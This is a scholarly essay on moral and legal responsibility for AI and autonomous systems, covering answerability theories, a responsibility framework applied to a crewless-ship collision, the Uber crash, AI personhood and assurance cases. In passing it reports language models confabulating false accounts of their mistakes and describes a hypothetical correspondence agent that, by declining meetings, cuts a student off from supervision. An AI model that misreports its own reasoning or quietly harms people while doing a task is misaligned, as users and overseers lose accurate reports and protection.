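The York comment says that actors give explanations to people, but does not specify which people. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, shows why this matters by citing a study that found the World Bank highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A hospital could likewise satisfy its regulator and tell its patients nothing. Lechterman also argues that holding someone accountable can establish whether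 they met a standard, but not what the standard should be. A normative explanation therefore achieves less where people still disagree about what makes a system safe enough to release.

### Answerability

York's first feature overlaps with what philosophers call answerability, which means being open to a legitimate demand to justify what one did. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) treats it as one of three distinct kinds of responsibility. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability involves judging a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. Shoemaker's "accountability" is therefore narrower than Bovens's, which includes giving an explanation. Porter's thesis used "attributability" for a link to an outcome that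 lets others ask for one's reasons, which is closer to Shoemaker's answerability.

Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. One of Shoemaker's examples is a serial killer's mother who cannot stop caring for him although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker holds that her care reflects on who she is, but that she has no reasons for it that anyone could ask her to defend. Smith replies that the care probably does rest on reasons, such as their shared history, because a mother who gave him up at birth would be unlikely to feel it. For Smith, blaming someone always includes demanding that they justify themselves. If Smith is right, York's two features are harder to separate in morality than in law, where a court can order payment without asking for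 reasons. Porter and colleagues treat the actor's reasons as important in deciding on blame, which fits Smith's view.

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (2023), by Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, defines accountability in terms of answerability. It also addresses consequences, listing enforcement among the goals of accountability alongside compliance, reporting and oversight. It observes that policymakers emphasise some of these goals over others. York's division makes it easier to describe what is missing when they emphasise reporting and neglect enforcement.

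Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did everything the duty required. People can therefore be answerable for sheer bad luck, which neither Shoemaker nor Smith accepts. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a blameless lorry driver whose vehicle hits and kills a child. On Shoemaker's view the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. On Kiener's view he owes the family at least an acknowledgement and an assurance that he took care, and he would show them disrespect if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

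Kiener's account gives a moral reason for York's observation that more people must explain than will face consequences. If an autonomous lorry kills someone, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers all had duties to guard against such accidents. The account also requires that each of them caused the death, which is less clear. When the facts are clear, Kiener allows a short answer, perhaps only that the person did their best and failed. A grieving family might accept that answer from one driver, but would probably want more if four teams all gave it.

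### The Edinburgh project

Making Systems Answer, the Edinburgh-led project that UKRI funded alongside AR-TAS, centred on answerability. The philosopher Shannon Vallor led it, working with the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos and others. In the podcast interview with Riley, Vallor said that software alone cannot be answerable, but that an autonomous system also includes people and organisations, and the project aimed to make that whole system answerable. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer*, the team published a handbook for organisations in 2025 and built a prototype of a dialogue tool to help organisations answer to the people their systems affect.

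Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, argue that a lack of knowledge or control is not what makes responsibility for autonomous systems distinctively difficult, because people often don't fully understand or control their own actions either. They imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and honestly cannot say why. The doctor must still answer to the patient, and the patient's distress may make the doctor more careful. If an autonomous system makes the diagnosis instead and a team checks a sample of its results, neither the patient nor the team knows who must answer. But a doctor who had invented, built and deployed the system alone would clearly have to answer, despite being unable to explain its output.

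Vallor and Vierkant conclude that what is missing is a person whom the patient trusted and who is vulnerable to the patient's reaction. Porter's delegation argument leads to the same conclusion about the lone inventor, based on the decision to use the system. In the team's case, it implies that whoever made the final decision to deploy the system must justify it. But that person may never meet the patient or feel any pressure to change.

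On this view, an answer can be an apology, a remedy or a reform as well as an explanation, and people may owe one even when they are not to blame. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who must answer to a stranded passenger but can do little except point to an app, so the passenger's anger improves nothing. York's warning is about companies that explain without facing consequences. The desk agent example shows that a company can also direct people's reactions at an employee who cannot change anything.

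The project's *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (2025) found that before people find a system trustworthy, they often need answers about what it will do in future and how an organisation has built its values into it. York's insulin example covers explanations of a particular decision, but not what an organisation will do next. The paper also found that members of the public and professionals differed over what counts as harm.

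The York and Edinburgh teams tried to bring their approaches together. On 10 July 2023, the four teams working on responsibility in the UKRI programme, including York and Edinburgh, met to share early findings and identify common ground. They then set out that common ground in a joint statement, RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*, to start a wider conversation about what matters most in responsibility for these systems. The declaration did not commit the wider programme or the researchers' universities.

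### Machines that state their reasons

The York comment appeared two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A chatbot can now write all three insulin explanations, including the normative one, so the claim that machines do not explain may seem wrong.

What a chatbot writes about itself is unreliable, but that alone cannot show that only people give explanations. Vallor and Vierkant report that language models often confabulate when challenged to explain their mistakes, meaning that they produce a plausible but false account. Vallor and Vierkant also cite research suggesting that people often do not know why they acted and make up reasons.

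How much this unreliability matters depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor can check the chatbot's justification by finding out whether simpler treatments have failed and whether insulin is likely to help. The justification may be sound even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its recommendation. But an investigator tracing the cause of a fatal recommendation needs to know how the model reached it, and the chatbot's own account is poor evidence because it may be confabulated. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet identify the main factors behind a large language model's output. They are also sceptical about automating justifications, because facts in a dataset cannot determine which moral principle should take priority.

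A better defence of the York claim is that explaining oneself to a forum involves a commitment. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that statements and promises always create commitments for one party and entitlements for the other, and that chatbots therefore open a new kind of responsibility gap. It also argues that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy, currently a dominant approach, cannot close this gap. This challenges any attempt to extend Porter's delegation argument to chatbots, because in that argument a proxy acts in the principal's name.

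The challenge is weaker when a person adopts the machine's words. A doctor who checks the chatbot's reasons for giving insulin and then explains them to the patient has made a commitment that the patient can hold the doctor to. If the chatbot gives the same reasons directly to the patient, the hospital needs to decide beforehand who will answer for them.

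## Four senses of responsibility, applied to a collision at sea

A hospital that chooses someone to answer for a chatbot must still decide what that person is responsible for, and in what sense. The AR-TAS team offered a method for such questions in a preprint, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which they revised for the *Journal of Responsible Technology* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025). They analyse the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and provide a notation for diagramming the results, with arrows from actors to occurrences.

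An actor can be an AI system, an individual human or an institution, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. There are seven kinds of occurrence: decisions, actions and omissions by people and institutions; the same three by AI systems, marked with an asterisk to distinguish them; and consequences, such as a collision or an injury. Under this scheme an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility or liability, so if its omission causes a death, an inquiry into either must also examine individuals or institutions.

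### The conditions for each sense

The four senses of responsibility are causal, role, liability and moral, and they come from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability, a distinction they take from the philosopher Gary Watson.

| Sense | What it means | Conditions | What it is necessary for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the occurrence | Passes the NESS test | Liability and attributability |
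| Role | The actor's role carries tasks, moral duties or legal duties | None, but the role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with other duties | A legal duty is necessary for liability; a moral duty, or a general moral standard, for moral accountability |
| Liability | The actor is legally open to punishment or an order to pay compensation | Crime: the forbidden conduct, plus intention, recklessness or knowledge. Negligence: a duty of care, a breach that caused the harm, and harm within the scope of the duty | – |
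| Moral: attributability | The actor is an author of the occurrence | Causation, control and knowledge | Moral accountability |
| Moral: accountability | The actor deserves blame | Attributability, plus falling short of a moral duty or a general standard of care or respect | – |

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the NESS test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that factor. Suppose two leaks each let in enough water to sink a boat. The boat would still have sunk if only one of them had been there, so it seems that neither leak caused the sinking. The NESS test counts both as causes, because each is necessary within a set that leaves out the other. The test does not rank causes by importance.

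Causing harm is not enough for liability or blame. Porter and colleagues think confusion about this does damage. For example, NHS England advises patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Avoiding the word could make it harder to learn how the harm came about.

Some of the conditions are more complicated than they appear in the table. An employer can be vicariously liable for harm that only an employee caused, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that this complicates the link between causation and liability. The knowledge condition requires that the actor was not ignorant and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Taken literally, this would excuse people whose ignorance was their own fault, though in their example Porter and colleagues ask only what each actor would or could have foreseen.

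### The collision

A crewless cargo ship is sailing between two ports under the control of an operator on shore. The operator sees that the ship will hit a crewed vessel unless it changes course, but the connection fails before they can send a command. The ship detects the failure and switches to autonomous mode. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. A neural network combines data from the cameras, lidar, radar and echo-sounders. Its training data included poor images, but these are so bad that it does not identify the other vessel in time.

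The other crew expect the ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. They can track its position, course and speed by radio, but the signal does not show what it will do next. By the time they realise it will not turn, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

The lost connection, the missing command, the neglected cameras and the network's failure all count as causes. So does the vessel manufacturer's earlier decision that the collision-avoidance system was safe to install. For roles, Porter and colleagues assume that the communications provider, the operator, the owner, the vessel manufacturer, the sensor manufacturer and the collision-avoidance system's developer all had legal duties to prevent the steps that led to the collision. The system itself has only tasks. They raise but do not answer the hard question of when engineers have done enough to make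 the system safe, given that no such network can classify every obstacle correctly.

To establish negligence, the families' lawyer would have to show that one of these actors breached its duty and so caused the deaths. Tracing the software's failure to particular people may be extremely complicated, so the lawyer may prefer to sue over the cameras. Porter and colleagues suppose that a claim succeeds against the vessel manufacturer, either in negligence or under a product liability statute. The owner might also be prosecuted under a British regulation that applies when a ship breaks the collision rules, unless the owner took all reasonable precautions. That offence requires no guilty mind, and a product liability claim need not show negligence, so neither fits the conditions in the table. Porter and colleagues left such rules out for simplicity, but the rules matter a good deal in the example.

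The operator could not send the command once the connection had failed, so the control condition for moral responsibility is not met and the failure to send it is not attributable to the operator. But the operator may have been able to warn the crewed vessel by some other means. If so, and if keeping silent breached a moral duty, the operator could share the blame for the deaths, provided the other conditions were also met. The missing warning was a cause only if an earlier one would have given the crew time to turn. The operator may also have reasonably trusted the ship to avoid the collision by itself, as its designers intended.

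The case for blaming the owner is stronger. The owner could have had the cameras maintained, and could foresee that neglecting them would make a collision more likely. If the owner also failed to take the care it owed to other sailors, it deserves blame. The preprint adds that an inquiry should ask whether the people concerned were careless or under heavy pressure to save time and money.

The case against the manufacturer depends mainly on knowledge. It could have refused to approve the system, unless the people who decided were acting under duress. Porter and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that the network's limits might lead to a fatal collision, and conclude that it plausibly meets the conditions for attributability. The manufacturer presumably knew that some obstacles would defeat the network, but not which ones or when. The framework has no rule for how specific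 foresight must be, so it doesn't settle whether this knowledge is enough.

### Blaming the nearest person

The operator was at the controls and had the job of avoiding collisions, so a hasty inquiry might have looked no further. Porter and colleagues want the framework to expose this kind of injustice. A "liability sink" is a person who bears the legal liability for a wider system's failure, often because that person is the easiest to sue. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame in the same way. The researcher Madeleine Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the shock of a crash.

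*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, uses the death of Elaine Herzberg as its main real example. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The paper reconstructs the crash from the official accident report and other accounts. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and lost the record of her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. The car had limited automatic braking and relied on a safety driver, who was distracted and intervened too late. Uber's self-driving division had assessed the risks poorly and had not checked that the driver was paying attention. Prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with the family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

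The driver had been negligent, but it was unjust that the driver alone bore criminal liability. The criteria for roles help to explain what went wrong, because the company had underestimated how readily people stop watching a machine that usually works. But a clearer concept of responsibility would not have forced the company to answer in court. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test important questions of civil liability.

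Doctors face a similar risk when they follow a program's mistaken recommendation. One study that Porter and colleagues cite advises that, until product liability law changes, health services should use only tools that present information without recommending a treatment.

The reverse injustice occurs when institutions blame the machine to avoid responsibility themselves. A company might claim that its system acted independently, or that moral responsibility has passed to the system. The framework rules out the second claim, because an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility. It allows a more modest defence, that the company could not have foreseen what the system would do. If that is true, the knowledge condition supports the company.

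### The conflict with Porter's thesis

In the 2021 thesis, Porter blocked that defence by treating delegation as an exception to the control and knowledge conditions. Porter is also the lead author of the framework, which makes both conditions necessary for attributability and has no such exception. David, the care-home manager, could not have foreseen how the lifting robot would hurt Tom. The injury is still attributable to him under the thesis, but not under a strict reading of the framework.

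The preprint nearly resolves the difference. It reports several views of responsibility gaps, including one on which they arise only when a system behaves in unforeseen ways, and even then the harm traces back to those who voluntarily accepted the risk of using it. This matches the thesis's conclusion, but Porter and colleagues do not build it into their conditions, and the journal version omits the passage. The preprint also states that the work does not propose a solution to responsibility gaps, so the framework leaves unresolved the gap that the thesis set out to close.

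The width of the gap depends on how an investigator describes the occurrence. David's decision to introduce the robots was voluntary and informed, so it is attributable to him even if the injury is not. An investigator could also describe the consequence as "an injury from a robot", which David could have foreseen. The preprint notes that descriptions often affect where people place responsibility, but neither version of the paper says how general a description may be.

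Someone had neglected the cameras, so the collision does not raise this difficulty. But suppose the lenses had been clean, everyone had done their jobs well, and the network had failed because a wave hid part of a vessel at an unusual angle. If moral responsibility requires more knowledge than a general awareness that the network could fail, nobody would be morally responsible for the deaths.

In the journal version, Porter and colleagues write that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions, unless we allow that it can disappear. As a reply to Matthias, who argued that in some cases nobody is responsible, this assumes its conclusion. It is also hard to reconcile with the preprint's criticism of UNESCO, whose recommendation on AI ethics says that responsibility and liability should always be attributable to people involved in a system's life cycle. Porter and colleagues called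 this misguided, partly because a system can cause harm through emergent behaviour without any of those people having done wrong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that if machines cannot be responsible, an inquiry has to go on to the people behind them, though it may find that none of them meets the conditions for responsibility.

A company can know and control more than any one employee, so holding institutions responsible might seem to close the gap. The thesis placed responsibility only with human agents, which excludes companies. The framework includes them, but only in the weak sense that a company's moral agency is reducible to that of its members. Porter and colleagues explain in the preprint that it would be inconsistent to exclude AI systems for lacking the capacity to choose and foresee while including companies as entities in their own right, since companies may lack it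 too.

This brings the framework closer to the thesis, but it limits what institutions can add. Suppose one of the shipowner's employees knew about the salt and another controlled the maintenance budget, but neither knew what the other did. If the company's agency is only the sum of theirs, it is unclear whether the company had both the knowledge and the control, since neither employee had both. Porter and colleagues suggest naming the institution at first when nobody knows who made a decision, which is useful, but investigators still have to find the people who made it.

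### Whether the machine could be responsible

Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because such systems are not voluntary actors, meaning that they cannot choose to act otherwise. The argument needs an account of choice, which the paper does not provide. The ship's software selects one course from several, and a determinist might say that people do nothing fundamentally different. The thesis was more cautious and treated the exclusion of machines as a fact about present systems that could change.

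In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant for practical reasons, rather than because of the nature of the machine. They argue that societies can divide this bundle, so an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no responsible person to find.

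Leibo and colleagues take their precedent from maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself. Shipowners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so if they do not appear, a court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software. In York's example, the families might get compensation by having the crewless ship arrested, even if they could not find its owner.

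This does not show that the ship's software is to blame. Selling a ship can raise money for the families, but it does not get them an explanation from anyone who neglected the cameras. Leibo and colleagues would reject the contrast between moral and legal personhood, because they regard both as statuses that a community confers. Their argument is stronger against York's exclusion of AI systems from liability than against this contrast. York excludes AI systems because no legal system treats them as persons, and legislators could change that.

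Limited personhood could also encourage the evasion that worries the York group. If courts sanction the machine whenever nobody can find its owner, owners have a reason to hide their connection to it. Leibo and colleagues recognise that people may deliberately obscure who controls an agent. They suggest requiring agents to register and to hold capital or insurance against the damage they might do.

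### Agents that work for long periods or in teams

The collision follows from a few identifiable failures, but an AI agent that works for weeks may cause harm through many small acts, none of them serious alone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. Over time, by declining meetings, it cuts a student off from supervision. This can count as a consequence under York's scheme, but the leader may not meet the control and knowledge conditions, having delegated the work precisely to avoid checking each message.

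Baum and colleagues hold the leader answerable anyway. They ask whether the leader gave the agent suitable goals and limits in advance, inspected what it did and revised the instructions in response. Even a leader who did all this well owes the student an answer, because the role gave the leader an earlier chance to take precautions. If the agent failed to follow sound instructions because of its design, its provider must answer too. The argument extends Kiener's account of answerability without fault. It deals with unforeseen harm more directly than York's framework does and does not require the machine to be a proxy. But it establishes only that someone owes an answer, not who must pay compensation.

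Teams of agents are harder to fit into any of these accounts, and Baum and colleagues leave them out. The York preprint suggests treating a swarm of AI systems either as many actors, which could produce a very long list of causes, or as one, which could hide whose component failed. Even a single agent can raise this second problem because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, it may combine a base model from one company with fine-tuning from another and data from a third.

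### The responsibility assurance case

Makers of safety-critical systems typically prepare a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that the system is acceptably safe, for review by a regulator or an independent assessor. Ryan and colleagues propose including responsibility diagrams in the evidence. Engineers first draw the people, institutions and AI systems involved, with their tasks and duties. They then apply prompts such as "late" or "insufficient" to each task, and ask what would happen if it failed in that way and who would be responsible.

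Ryan and colleagues try this on a program that predicts whether someone with type 2 diabetes will develop a related condition or have an event such as a heart attack within six months. Records from less deprived patients outnumbered those from more deprived patients by 20 to 1. About 15% of the data for the more deprived group was missing, compared with about 5% for the other. The clinic staff had kept the records for ordinary care, so nobody had the job of collecting data to train an AI system. Ryan and colleagues give the developer the new task of compensating for the bias and making any remaining risk clear. Engineers can do this before any patient comes to harm, and without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

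The white paper also changes the framework by replacing attributability and accountability with answerability, which does not imply blame. Ryan and colleagues consider the two original terms too condemnatory for safety work, which depends on people reporting mistakes without fear. The change suits engineers, but it removes the framework's explicit test for when blame is fair.

AR-TAS had promised a "responsibility assurance case", but the white paper provides only a kind of evidence for use in an ordinary safety case. It does not set out the claims about responsibility that a separate case would have to establish, and it leaves to future work the criteria for deciding whether someone is answerable or merely a cause. Experts gave positive initial feedback, but Ryan and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a real safety case.
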